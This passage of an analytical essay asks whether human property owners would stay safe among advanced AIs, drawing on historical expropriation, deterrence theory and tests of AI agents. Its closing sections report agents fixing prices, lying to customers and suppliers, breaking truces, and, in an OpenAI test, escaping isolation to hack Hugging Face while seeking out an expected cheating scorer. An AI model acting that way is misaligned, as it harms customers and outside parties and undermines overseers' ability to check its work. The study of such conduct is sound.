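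The government offered western nations worse terms over time, which suggests that their distrust did not do it great harm, since it might otherwise have offered better terms to win them back. Carlos and her co-authors cite an index by the political scientist Arthur Spirling, who compared conciliatory and harsh language in land agreements from 1784 to 1911 and found that the language grew harsher over the nineteenth century. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concludes that the government used its military strength to pay less for Indian land. Many nations also kept signing treaties until Congress ended the practice in 1871, probably because they had few alternatives. Assadi may be right that removal made some of them fight harder, but their distrust did less harm to the United States as they grew weaker.

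The United States still lost many people in these wars. Access Genealogy, a family-history website and not a scholarly source, reports more than 40 Indian wars under the United States, with about 19,000 deaths among white people. It is unclear how many of these deaths resulted from broken promises.

### Secure property for the settlers

Farrell, Burow and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, compared each tribe's earliest documented territory in the contiguous United States with its present land. The total area fell by 98.9 per cent when they counted overlapping territories separately for each tribe, and by 93.9 per cent when they counted the overlaps once. Of the tribes in the historical records, 42.1 per cent have no recognised land today. The rest have on average 2.6 per cent of their former area, and this land is less likely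 than their former land to lie above oil and gas.

These figures are approximate, because Farrell and colleagues had to record historical territories by county and the records are incomplete. They cover all lost land, including land that tribes sold. An article from the Independent Institute, a think tank, puts payments for Indian land at about $800 million by the twentieth century. Carlos and her co-authors describe the transfers as ranging from free exchange to outright theft, so the 98.9 per cent loss can't all be called expropriation, even though some treaties weren't voluntary sales.

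The larger problem for Assadi's argument is that settlers' property rights grew stronger as Indigenous rights grew weaker, as Carlos and her co-authors find. In 1840, shortly after the army had marched the Cherokees west, Alexis de Tocqueville wrote that no other country's people had a keener love of property than Americans. White farmers evidently did not stop farming out of fear that the army would take their land too.

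By Assadi's own account, the fear spread to the western tribes, who held the same kind of title as the Cherokees. No white farmer had that kind of title. Robbing humans might therefore frighten only other humans, unless it also cast doubt on the terms on which some AIs held property.

A group of Indigenous communities in Michigan held some of their land on the same terms as settlers. In the late 1830s officials urged them to move west, but only 651 people went, out of a population of 7,600 to 8,300. By 1850 about 6,000 lived on reservations in Michigan or on land they had bought at public sales, using savings from the annual payments for land they had given up. Shared terms may have helped them stay, because anyone who wanted to cancel a title bought at one of these sales would have had to explain why a settler's title from the same sale was still valid. But Carlos and her co-authors think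 they were probably able to stay because Michigan's climate and soil made it less attractive to settlers than Georgia.

### Tasmania, the case Assadi concedes

Assadi considers nineteenth-century Tasmania the most plausible case in which the stronger side clearly benefited from taking everything. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years earlier, and its small population gradually lost much of its technology. When Europeans arrived around 1800, he says, Tasmanians lived in family bands and had no government to negotiate with. The two sides had no treaty or common court. Settlers and Tasmanians killed each other in scattered attacks, and the colonists eventually moved the few surviving Tasmanians to a penal settlement on another island, where most of them died. Assadi describes the Tasmanians as basically extinct, though he acknowledges a surviving population descended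 from Tasmanian women and seal hunters.

He does not estimate how much the colonists lost by doing this, but he evidently thinks it was little compared with gaining an island. He also does not suggest that it made British landowners worry about their own estates. The Tasmanians had no part in any of the arrangements the colonists relied on to deal with one another, so robbing them did not lead anyone whose investment or labour the colonists needed to expect the same treatment.

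Assadi thinks relations between AIs and humans will differ from this because the gap in ability will start out smaller and, if people follow his advice, both will already belong to the same property system. Filan asked whether the gap would eventually become that large. Assadi agreed that it would, but expected humans and AIs to have shared a system for a long time by then. His answer therefore depends on the system lasting after the gap has opened. Tasmania provides no evidence on whether it would, because there was no shared system to begin with, and the Cherokee case gives some reason to doubt that it would.

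### Conquered people who kept something

Assadi's examples of restraint mostly concern rulers and nobles. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles after the conquest of Mexico, and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its lands. In India, the royal house of Hyderabad kept its lands and titles throughout British rule. Even the Mongols, he says, gave up a plan to kill the people of conquered China and turn the country into pasture, after the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead.

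Assadi mentions these cases only briefly, but they support his claim that conquest need not mean total expropriation. They offer less reassurance to people who produce nothing. He says the Spanish ennobled Aztec royals to make Mexico easier to run, since everyone already accepted them as rulers. The Chinese in his account survived as taxpayers. In both cases the conquerors had plenty to gain from leaving people where they were and didn't need to worry about the wider effect on property.

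Hyderabad's royal house lost its position in 1948, the year after British rule ended. The Indian constitution promised former princes a yearly payment, but Parliament abolished the payments in 1971. The princes had reached terms with the British, and the Indian state that followed took most of what those terms had let them keep. Humans who reach an understanding with one generation of AIs would likewise depend on the next generation to honour it.

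When Filan said that conquerors often enslaved people, as the Romans did, Assadi replied that even the Romans did not take most of the land in Gaul. Filan then asked about partial expropriation, which is common and presumably sometimes benefits the taker. Assadi agreed that it can be rational, and he thinks Jefferson's plan made economic sense, though he does not call it just. This concedes a lot, because he estimates that with modern farming a tribe would have needed perhaps 10 per cent of its land, so the policy he presents as the sensible alternative would still have taken about nine-tenths of it.

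Assadi told Filan that if humans deny AIs all rights and eventually fight them, "we may end up like the Cherokees or something", left with less than we were supposed to get but still something. He also expects wars and revolutions to continue in a world of mixed human and AI states, and some people to lose their property in them. He predicts only that most people will escape extinction and total robbery, a much weaker claim than that the woman in the first section will keep both her house and her shares.

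### War Communism

Russia is Assadi's main example of what happens when a government attacks property itself. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants, banned private trade and took steps towards abolishing money. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and that the population of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg fell by almost 60 per cent.

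The economy collapsed, but these figures can't show how much of the collapse the policy caused. Assadi does not give a starting year in the interview. If the comparison is with 1913, the last full year of peace, some of the fall happened before the Bolsheviks took power. His post also mentions the damage from the First World War and the civil war. Armies conscripted workers and horses, cut railway lines and separated factories from their coal, which would have reduced output even if every owner had kept his factory. People also leave cities when food runs out, regardless of who owns the shops.

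The recovery later in the 1920s doesn't answer the question either, because War Communism and the main fighting ended at about the same time. Better harvests and busier factories could have come from peace, the return of private trade, or both. A better test would compare similar factories nationalised at different dates, or regions with equally heavy fighting under different governments.

The effect of expropriation is easiest to see in farming. A peasant who expects soldiers to take whatever his family doesn't eat has little reason to sow more than the family needs. This probably explains part of the fall in the harvest, though war and bad weather also reduced it. The fall is good evidence that producers need some security, and Assadi's other examples also support this. He notes that the Nordic social democratic parties gave up their Marxist plans to abolish private property before they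 gained power, and that modern China combines a large public sector with a great deal of capitalism.

But the Bolsheviks attacked almost everybody's property at once, whereas AIs could rob humans while keeping every promise to one another. The United States is closer to the AI case, and its economy grew. Instead of Russia, Assadi needs a case in which robbing an outside group made the robbers' own economy collapse.

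### Aristocrats who were no longer needed

European landowners might seem a better comparison for human rentiers, since many lived on rents and gradually lost their importance as soldiers, officials and farm managers. Their fates varied widely. Russia's Bolshevik government abolished landlords' ownership without compensation the day after it took power, by which time peasants had already begun to seize estates. The French revolutionaries confiscated the land of nobles who fled, but many nobles who stayed kept theirs, and in 1825 the restored monarchy granted compensation to those who had lost land.

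British aristocrats suffered no general confiscation. Cheap imported grain reduced their rents from the 1870s, inheritance taxes rose, and many families sold land, but they could invest the proceeds elsewhere. The law that protected a duke's estate also protected a shopkeeper's house and a bank's mortgages, so few people with any property would have gained from abolishing it.

British aristocrats also had advantages that humans might lack in a world of AIs. When their economic decline began, they still dominated Parliament, and other people saw them as members of the same species. They could train as lawyers, marry the heirs to industrial fortunes or sit on company boards.

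*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) adds an example from Japan. The samurai were the most skilled swordsmen in the world, but they were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles, and they lost their position in society after the Meiji Restoration of 1868. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, treats this as a milder version of what happened to Indigenous peoples under colonialism, which he considers the closest precedent for a very bad outcome from AI. He is more worried about the people who will control AI than about AIs that act for themselves. In his scenario, these people no longer need everyone else's labour, so they have no reason to maintain the institutions that protect the rest of society.

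### Which owners survived?

| Owners | Law shared with the takers | Contact | Use to the takers | Force of their own | What they kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokees in Georgia | Treaties and federal courts | Gradual | Productive farmers on valuable land | Little by the 1830s | Poor compensation and land further west |
| Michigan communities | Same title as settlers for land they bought | Gradual | Unclear | Little | Some land in Michigan |
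| Tasmanians | None | Sudden | None that settlers recognised | Little | Almost nothing |
| Aztec nobles | Spanish law, after the conquest | Sudden | Helped to govern | Little after defeat | Noble status, for some |
| Hyderabad's royal house | Its own rule under British supremacy | Gradual | Helped to govern | Limited | Lands and titles until 1948 |
| British aristocrats | Same as other owners | Gradual | Declining | Political power at first | Title to their property, though many sold land |

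A shared legal system seems to have helped weaker owners most when they held the same kind of title as people the takers needed. British aristocrats did, and so did the Michigan communities for the land they bought. The Cherokees had treaties, lawyers and a favourable ruling from the US Supreme Court, but only Indigenous nations held their kind of title, so the government could ignore it without casting doubt on any white farmer's deed.

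Gradual contact looks less important than Assadi suggests. The Cherokees had dealt with Europeans for generations and still lost their land, while some Aztec nobles kept a privileged position after a sudden conquest. The weaker owners' usefulness explains more, but only where the stronger society wanted their work or cooperation more than their land. In North America, the ability to fight also mattered greatly. The United States bought land while war with Indigenous nations looked dangerous and offered worse terms as the danger faded, much as Fearon's theory would predict.

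These cases are weak evidence about AI. Writers on both sides of the debate chose most of them because they already illustrated a point, and six cases that differ in at least four ways will fit many explanations. In every case both groups were human, and the stronger one still depended on human labour. No group in the table was permanently unable to work, fight or govern while a far more capable group beside it did all three.

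## Can law hold among agents who obey only when it pays?

The Cherokees won in the Supreme Court but lost their land anyway, because nobody with the power to enforce the ruling did so. Human owners would run the same risk if AIs staffed the police and the courts. Grace, Barnett and Assadi all rely on AIs to punish each other for theft, and none assumes that AIs would care about the law for its own sake. Their arguments therefore depend on a legal system that works even when everyone in it, including the judges, obeys the law only out of self-interest.

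### The arithmetic of a secret crime

To analyse agents who obey the law only when they gain by it, economists usually use the model in Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). In this model, a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else, but offend because they face different gains and losses. The model does not depend on a theory of conscience or upbringing, so it applies easily to an AI.

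Let *g* be what the agent gains if it gets away with the crime, *L* what it loses if the police catch it, and *p* the chance that they do. An agent that cares only about the average result offends when

(1 − *p*) × *g* > *p* × *L*.

In Byrnes's pandemic example, the AI stands to double its wealth and has a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. If capture would cost it everything, *g* and *L* are both 1, measured as multiples of its present wealth. The AI goes ahead because its expected gain is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, or a fifth of its wealth. It would be deterred only if the chance of capture were above 50 per cent.

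The threshold of one half depends on what the AI has to lose and how it feels about risk.

| Version of the example | The AI obeys if the chance of capture is above |
|---|---|
| As above | 50% |
| Capture also costs it future wages worth 3 | 20% |
| It has hidden half its wealth where no court can reach it | 67% |
| It has nothing to lose, because it owns nothing and expects to be shut down anyway | no chance is high enough |
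| Each extra unit of wealth matters less to it (value rises with the square root) | 29% |

Barnett's case is strongest for an AI that earns wages. He argues that a paperclip maker of roughly human ability would avoid theft because prison or deactivation would stop it from making or buying paperclips. At a 40 per cent chance of capture, the prospect of losing its wages is enough to deter it. But if its future income came from investments, a crime that doubled its wealth would also double that income, and the chance of capture needed to deter it would rise back to 50 per cent. Wages therefore deter crime better than capital does, which is a problem for Barnett's argument if successful AIs come to live mainly on what they own.

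An AI that values wealth less the more it has will also obey at 40 per cent. But the usual paperclip maker lacks this caution because it values the millionth paperclip as much as the first. Copies weaken deterrence further. If a hundred copies share one goal and the police destroy the one that committed the crime, the other ninety-nine can still use whatever that copy stole to pursue the goal. A court would have to trace the crime to the whole group and punish every copy.

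Catching most criminals may not be enough either. Suppose 1,000 AIs each take Byrnes's gamble ten times, doubling their wealth whenever they succeed. About 994 of them will be caught and lose everything. The remaining six or so will each be 1,024 times as rich as when they started, and together they will own about six times what all 1,000 owned at the beginning. Real police would presumably look harder at an agent whose wealth kept doubling. Still, the example shows how a legal system could punish nearly every offender and leave a few criminals rich enough to influence the police.

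### Byrnes and Barnett on why people obey

Byrnes gave the pandemic example in an exchange with Barnett in December 2024. Barnett had argued that denying AIs legal freedoms would create an arms race of mistrust, in which AIs hide their aims and people try to catch them out. Byrnes compared this to proposing that we stop burglars from picking locks at night by giving them the money. He said that wherever the law sets its limits, a capable AI that wants something forbidden will look for a covert way to get it. For example, an AI that wants to make paperclips can make more of them if it may own property, and more still if it can also start pandemics.

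He first wrote that such an AI would inevitably act deceptively. After Barnett objected, he changed this to say that it would *search* for deceptive strategies, and accepted that it might find none worth using.

Barnett replied that different goals don't cause crime and war by themselves. People with different goals mostly live in peace, and he thinks laws can be written so that the vast majority of misaligned AIs would have no strong reason to break them. He has a point about the choice of laws, since a ban on owning property frustrates almost any goal, whereas a ban on causing pandemics frustrates only agents that would gain from one. Byrnes thinks many AIs would gain, since they don't get sick and perhaps half of them would benefit from any great upheaval. His figure of half is a guess, but he adds that a tiny fraction would be enough to cause a disaster.

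Their deeper disagreement is about what motivates people. Byrnes says it never occurs to him to steal or murder, so the risk is not what stops him. He suspects that anyone who studied crime for months, as seriously as Barnett has studied economics, would find profitable offences with a negligible chance of getting caught. He thinks almost everyone has an innate drive to do what looks good to the people they respect, and that this drive accounts for much of the behaviour that economists attribute to incentives. He guesses that about 1 per cent of people lack it. The other 99 per cent shame and punish them, even when they lose something by it, and supply the police, judges, soldiers and tax inspectors.

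Suppose a criminal has to corrupt a policeman, a prosecutor and a judge, and that whether each is corruptible is independent of the others. His chance of success is one in a million if 1 per cent of officials are corruptible, and about 97 per cent if 99 per cent are. Byrnes objects that Barnett applies intuitions from a society where few officials are corruptible to one where nearly all are.

Barnett thinks that people avoid deceit mainly because it usually fails. If cheats did well, others would copy them until cheating became normal. His example is students using ChatGPT to write their schoolwork, which spread because it worked. Schools may respond with supervised exams, which would make honesty the better strategy again. He also points out that humans did not start out with property rights, contract law or banks. People adopted these institutions because they made cooperation easier, and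 only later came to feel that they ought to respect them. He regards only more basic motives as innate, such as preferring a room at 20 degrees to one at 10. Rational AIs that faced similar problems in similar situations should therefore adopt similar institutions, and similar motives for respecting them.

Byrnes accepts that people learn their norms from their culture, but says they have an innate drive to follow whatever those norms are. This seems to be the better account of the disagreement. Barnett explains why a group of AIs would want a law of property, but not why one of them would obey it when it could steal without getting caught, or why another would bother to punish a theft that did it no harm.

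The cheating students are a problem for both of them. The students have the same innate drives as everyone else, yet many cheated once it became easy, so the drive to follow norms can't be as reliable as Byrnes suggests. But supervising exams works as a remedy only if the supervisors can't be bribed. Byrnes's evidence is also thin in places. He mentions a scientist he knows, whom he describes as a sociopath and a pathological liar, who became head of research at a major university, but a single case can't show how often lying succeeds.

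### Could selfish enforcers do the job?

Even if nobody cared about the law, an official might enforce it for money. Suppose someone offers a police AI a bribe of 10 to ignore a theft. If the state pays 15 for reporting bribes, the police AI reports it, and anyone considering a bribe has to expect that. But the official who pays the rewards could also take a bribe, and so could whoever audits that official. Each extra layer of supervision makes corruption more expensive without removing the motive for it.

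Byrnes grants that two ruthless agents may cooperate if neither gets a chance to betray the other, or if a well-informed enforcer has enough force to punish them both. But he thinks the designers of a legal system for such agents would have to ask, at every step, who has physical access to weapons and money. He compares this to cryptocurrency design, which treats every participant as a potential thief. The task would be harder outside a computer network, because people have vulnerable bodies and see little of what goes on around them.

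The enforcers might also agree to change the rules. Barnett, like Assadi, thinks AIs may develop a norm against harming weaker agents. Byrnes answers that "norm" is a misleading word for agents with no drive to follow norms. Such agents obey only rules that somebody enforces by force, and the enforcers may find that they would all do better under different rules.

Human societies spend fairly little on enforcement, perhaps because most people need little watching. Becker reports that Americans spent about $6 billion in 1965 on police, courts, prisons and private protection such as guards and burglar alarms, or a little over 1 per cent of national income. He thinks the true figure was much higher. A society of callous agents would probably have to spend a larger share, although AIs could make surveillance much cheaper.

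Making crimes harder to commit could reduce the need to deter them. In 2025, Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control, compared his field to the procedures banks use to stop tellers from stealing. A teller who can't open the vault alone will leave the money there even without fear of prison. Such precautions are useful while people control the vaults, but if AIs ran the bank, people would depend on AIs to keep the procedures in place.

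### What research on obedience supports

In *Perceptual Deterrence*, Tyler (2024), a social psychologist at Yale, reviews studies of whether people commit fewer crimes when they think punishment is more likely. He concludes that deterrence often works but that its effect is usually weak. The perceived likelihood of punishment matters most, followed by its speed and then its severity. In one study of drug laws, perceived risk explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use.

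Tyler finds that legitimacy, the belief that an authority is entitled to obedience, influences whether people obey the law more than fear of punishment does. People judge legitimacy largely by whether the authorities act fairly, for example by hearing both sides and applying rules consistently. Those who consider the law legitimate also report crimes and serve on juries, so the motive that leads them to obey the law also helps to catch people who break it. This supports Byrnes. Tyler developed much of this theory himself, though he says that later research on courts and police has widely replicated the main finding.

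Deterrence might still work well on AIs. If most people would never take hard drugs or rob a bank anyway, changes in the risk of punishment can affect only the few who might, and will explain little of the overall variation in crime. We therefore can't learn from the studies how well fear of punishment would deter agents with no other reason to obey. The AIs in this debate would also commit only calculated crimes, and Tyler says that deterrence works better for economically motivated crimes, such as burglary, than for crimes committed in the heat of the moment.

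People also handle small risks badly. Tyler cites a suggestion that a risk of punishment has little or no effect until it reaches about 30 per cent. An AI that calculated as Becker assumes would respond even to a 1 per cent risk if the penalty were large enough, so harsh penalties might deter AIs better than they deter people. But no penalty can take more than the AI has to lose. If the chance of capture is 1 per cent, even the threat of losing everything deters only crimes that would gain the AI less than about a hundredth of what it has to lose.

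AIs that calculate better than people would also be harder to deter. Tyler says that legal systems rely heavily on people overestimating their chance of getting caught. When the authorities publicised a crackdown on drunken driving, offences fell, but they returned to their old level once drivers realised that the real risk was still low. AIs that estimated the risk correctly from the start would never have been deterred, so exaggerating the risk would not protect human property for long.

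The research gives Barnett more support on one point. In *Criminal Deterrence*, a review of the economics literature, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) found mixed evidence for deterrence overall. They found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to attractive legal work, but far less that it responds to severe sentences. Tyler likewise reports that rewards influence employees more than penalties do. If AIs are similar, Barnett's proposal to give them a lawful way to get what they want should reduce crime. But the workers in these studies lived in societies where people mostly obeyed the law and police mostly did their jobs.

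The hunter-gatherers Boehm describes enforce a property rule without police, by punishing a man who keeps his kill for himself. Barnett can fairly say that people must learn a rule so different from modern ownership. But the rule also needs many people who are willing to punish a skilled hunter who feeds them, which is the kind of motive Byrnes has in mind. Self-interest might explain that willingness too, since everyone who joins in gets meat. The two motives are hard to tell apart in a small band where everyone sees every carcass. They lead to different behavior when a theft is secret or the victim is of no use to anyone, and those are the cases that matter to humans who live on income from property.

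All this assumes that AIs have no inner motive to obey, but developers might be able to supply one. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes using legal rules, principles and methods to decide how AI systems should behave and to help make them comply. If that worked, courts would not have to make every crime unprofitable. But part of the original argument would be lost, because an AI that obeys the law when nobody is looking shares at least one human value. Byrnes made a related point to Barnett. If developers could make AIs with no desire to release pandemics, they could presumably also make AIs with no desire to own property, which would reduce the need to offer them rights.

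### Ruthless companies and states

Another participant, aogara, asked whether companies and warring states aren't already about as ruthless as future AIs would be. Companies that don't seek profit lose to those that do, and states must look after their own survival. Yet institutions keep most of them reasonably well behaved. The commenter also noted that European states came to tolerate several religions after long wars over them, and that democracy gives the losers of a political struggle a peaceful way back to power. If institutions can manage such agents, perhaps they can also manage misaligned AIs.

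Byrnes did not find this very reassuring, partly because states still fight wars and partly because of how companies behave now. Companies influence the agencies that regulate them, lobby for lower taxes and looser rules, and drive small shops out of business. Tobacco companies marketed cigarettes aggressively, and other firms sold leaded petrol or suppressed evidence about harmful chemicals. AIs that did the same could shape their own regulations, pollute more and push human wages below what people need to live on.

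Much of that conduct was legal, or became illegal only after the damage was done. An AI could therefore respect every property right and still make the owners much poorer. Shlegeris told Barnett that he would still be scared even if AIs were guaranteed to break no laws. He said most of his worries about losing power to them would go away if they also never lied, but noted that we don't hold people to that standard.

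Byrnes also gave reasons to think that AIs would be harder to govern than companies:

- **Human managers.** The people who run companies and governments need breathable air and a habitable planet, which limits what they will do for profit.
- **Scale.** A company grows by hiring people whose goals differ from its own. Many AIs could have identical goals and communicate much faster, so a few of them might end up with enormous resources.
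- **Copying.** An AI that can replicate itself might spread more like a virus than like a firm. Byrnes can imagine a world in which every chip already runs an AI able to defend it, but thinks that getting there would be dangerous.
- **A common victim.** All AIs might gain by agreeing to wipe out humans and take their property. Companies have no similar bargain available, because they need customers and staff.

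The point about managers is probably the strongest objection to the comparison. A chief executive who ordered a murder would need employees to carry it out, and any of them might refuse or go to the police. So companies don't show that law can govern agents with no regard for norms, since nearly everyone who works in them has some. The point about scale is a weaker objection to Barnett, who expects AIs to have various goals and to find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. On that point the two men disagree about how AI will develop, which can't be settled by looking at the history of companies.

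Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that the two also differ in ability. A company can far outdo any individual on a task that many employees can work on in parallel, but on a task that can't be split up, it performs at best like a very able human. A regulator with good lawyers can therefore usually understand what a company has done, given enough time. No court has had to judge a defendant whose plans none of its judges could understand.

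States are a closer comparison to advanced AI systems in one way, because no world police force can compel a great power to obey. States still keep many of their agreements because they expect to deal with each other again and can retaliate. But these incentives would do little to protect humans who live on income from property, who could not retaliate and would have no work to trade.

### Would AIs need law at all?

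Barnett expects AIs to adopt familiar institutions if they face similar problems in similar situations. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture Vincent Chiao of the University of Toronto gave at Oxford, offers a reason to doubt that their situation would be similar. According to the published abstract, the value of governing people by law depends on general human limits. People can retain and process only so much information, are prone to bias and favouritism, and find it hard to coordinate spontaneously in large numbers. General rules help them work around these limits. Advanced AIs do not share these limits, so they have less reason to value the rule of law.

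Traffic lights illustrate how people can lose a rule's protection when others no longer need the rule, even if nobody means them harm. Drivers stop at a red light even when the crossing is empty, because people can't reliably judge the speed of every approaching car or negotiate with all the drivers. Cars that exchanged their positions many times a second could cross without lights and waste less time. But if the city then took the lights down, a pedestrian who had relied on them to cross would be stuck on the pavement.

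Chiao also suggests that AI could help humans do without general rules. An AI judge might weigh every circumstance of a case, whereas a human judge has to apply a simple rule to avoid favouritism or error. That might produce fairer decisions, but people would find it harder to know in advance what they were entitled to and to check whether the judge had cheated them.

Even if Chiao's argument is correct, AIs may still have a use for property. Two AIs with perfect memories and no biases may want the same data centre, and neither will pay to build one if the other can take it. Greater intelligence doesn't remove this problem, because it comes from their conflicting goals. So the argument counts more strongly against simple, general rules than against enforceable claims as such.

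Human owners are protected by a simple, general rule that advanced AIs might not need. Ordinary property law lets a woman keep a field whether or not she grows anything on it, partly because no official could be trusted to work out who would use every field best. AIs might be able to work this out, and to agree in advance on which of them gets what and how to compensate an AI that loses by it. Their investments would then be secure without a rule that protects every owner, and the woman would keep her field only if the AIs had some reason to include her in the agreement.

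## Do today's AI agents keep to law, contracts and other people's property?

Byrnes and Barnett had to argue about ruthless AIs by analogy with cheating students, tobacco companies and a dishonest scientist. Researchers can now also observe AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. In several tests these agents could gain by breaking a rule, and in 2026 some of them broke into real companies' computers. The agents owned nothing and nobody could sue them, so their conduct is evidence about whether agents keep to rules by default, but not about whether owning property would restrain them.

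### Price-fixing in a simulated market

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, tests agents by having them run shops. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent in the main simulation runs a vending machine for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices, haggling with suppliers and paying daily fees. A model's score is its average over five runs. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that each agent starts with $500 and that only its final bank balance counts.

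In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents have vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. *Andon Labs*, a web page on tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, quotes instructions that threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. The agents therefore had a strong reason to win and faced no risk of a court fine for their methods.

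Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied this months later, and sold chocolate bars at a high markup to competitors in trouble. Inc. adds that it lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. It promised one customer a $3.50 refund, then decided not to pay it. Some of this is only hard bargaining, but price-fixing among competitors is illegal in the United States, and a customer who is promised a refund has a claim to it.

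Later models did not improve steadily. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also formed cartels and lied. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that the next model still fixed prices, but less often, and had stopped the other misconduct. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it did so to avoid the consequences, not for ethical reasons. Byrnes would regard that as fragile honesty, while Barnett could reply that this motive is enough.

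The misconduct returned a month later in another Claude model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that this model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations. In the Arena, it was the only one of three models to propose collusion. It also falsely told a supplier that a rival distributor had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

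In July 2026 Andon Labs put three newer models in the Arena. The models knew that their competitors were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. The balances below come from TechFeed, and the reports of broken truces come from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

| Model | Developer | Final balance | Truces it broke, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | about $7,400 | 2 |
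| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | about $7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | about $3,200 | 1 |

One of Sol's betrayals shows why such deals are hard to keep. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, waited for the others to agree, and then charged $2.14. If 300 customers a day all bought from the cheapest machine, and split equally when prices were the same, each agent would make a profit of $65 a day at $2.15. By charging one cent less, Sol would make $192 and the others would make nothing.

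The broken truces don't show that these agents would break lawful contracts. No court enforces a price-fixing agreement, and an agent that kept to one would have been a more reliable partner for other agents but worse for everyone who bought drinks. The refunds are better evidence of whether AIs would keep promises that the law protects, as human property owners would need them to. TechRepublic says that Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 across six Arena runs, though that figure would be more informative alongside the amount it owed them.

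The results give some support to Barnett's view that deceit usually fails. According to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's posts, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena without deceiving anyone. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessor and earned less, but Andon Labs suspects a technical cause. At its highest setting, the model reasoned for so long that it repeatedly had to condense its memory, and it did better when it reasoned less. In July the winner had proposed a cartel and betrayed it, although the agent that broke the most truces came second. The simulation does not yet show that honesty raises an agent's earnings, or that it lowers them much.

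Agents may also raise prices without making any deal. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents built on language models repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The agents soon charged more than they could have under competition, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how much more they charged. American law mainly targets agreements to fix prices, so firms that arrive at high prices separately may commit no offence, even though those prices would leave someone living on a fixed investment income poorer.

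Agents running real shops have been more prone to lose their own money than to cheat others. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and lost money partly because staff talked it into discounts. Futurism mentions a newsroom kiosk that failed under another agent's management. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers while people fill the machines for a fee. These shops are more realistic than the simulation, but they are a weak test of whether agents cheat, because an agent that gives its stock away has had little temptation to do so.

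### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

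OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a practice program through a specific flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other. Over five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They got into private datasets, database records and code repositories, and shared some of what they found. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, but with its safeguards against hacking turned off.

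The agents were trying to pass a test, not to make money. The test designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the practice programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw, so many agents had a task that they could not complete honestly. They worked out the right answers by other means within hours. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated, so they looked for information about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, and it found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them.

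OpenAI was not using a scorer that read the record, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had. Because they wrongly expected a check on cheating, the case is a rough test of deterrence, and that expectation led them to attack an unrelated company. An agent with an impossible task would fail whether it was caught cheating or stayed honest, so the threat gave it no reason to stop. Becker's model predicts the same for anyone with nothing to lose.

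Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope but continued on the grounds "task impossible, peers doing it". Among the exceptions, one agent refused to take part, and another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using its stolen access. A third asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when one objected that this would be manipulating a real person.

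Byrnes relies on the human habit of following norms even when nobody enforces them, and these agents showed only traces of it. They had learned enough about ethics to raise the right objections. "Peers doing it" also suggests that they followed one another's example, much as people do, which in this group meant joining the attack. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part.

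### Rules among the agents

While they were attacking Hugging Face, the agents developed rules for dealing with each other. They named an owner for each shared piece of work, and any agent could post a "hold" or a "veto" to stop the others from changing it. One agent found that another agent's file had disappeared and that the owner was not answering. It had a copy but hesitated to restore the file, because only the owner was supposed to do so. It looked up how others had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked it.

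Other agents were less careful. One gave the group about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and took silence as consent. After confusion over who had written which messages, at least 19 agents began signing theirs cryptographically so that others could verify the author.

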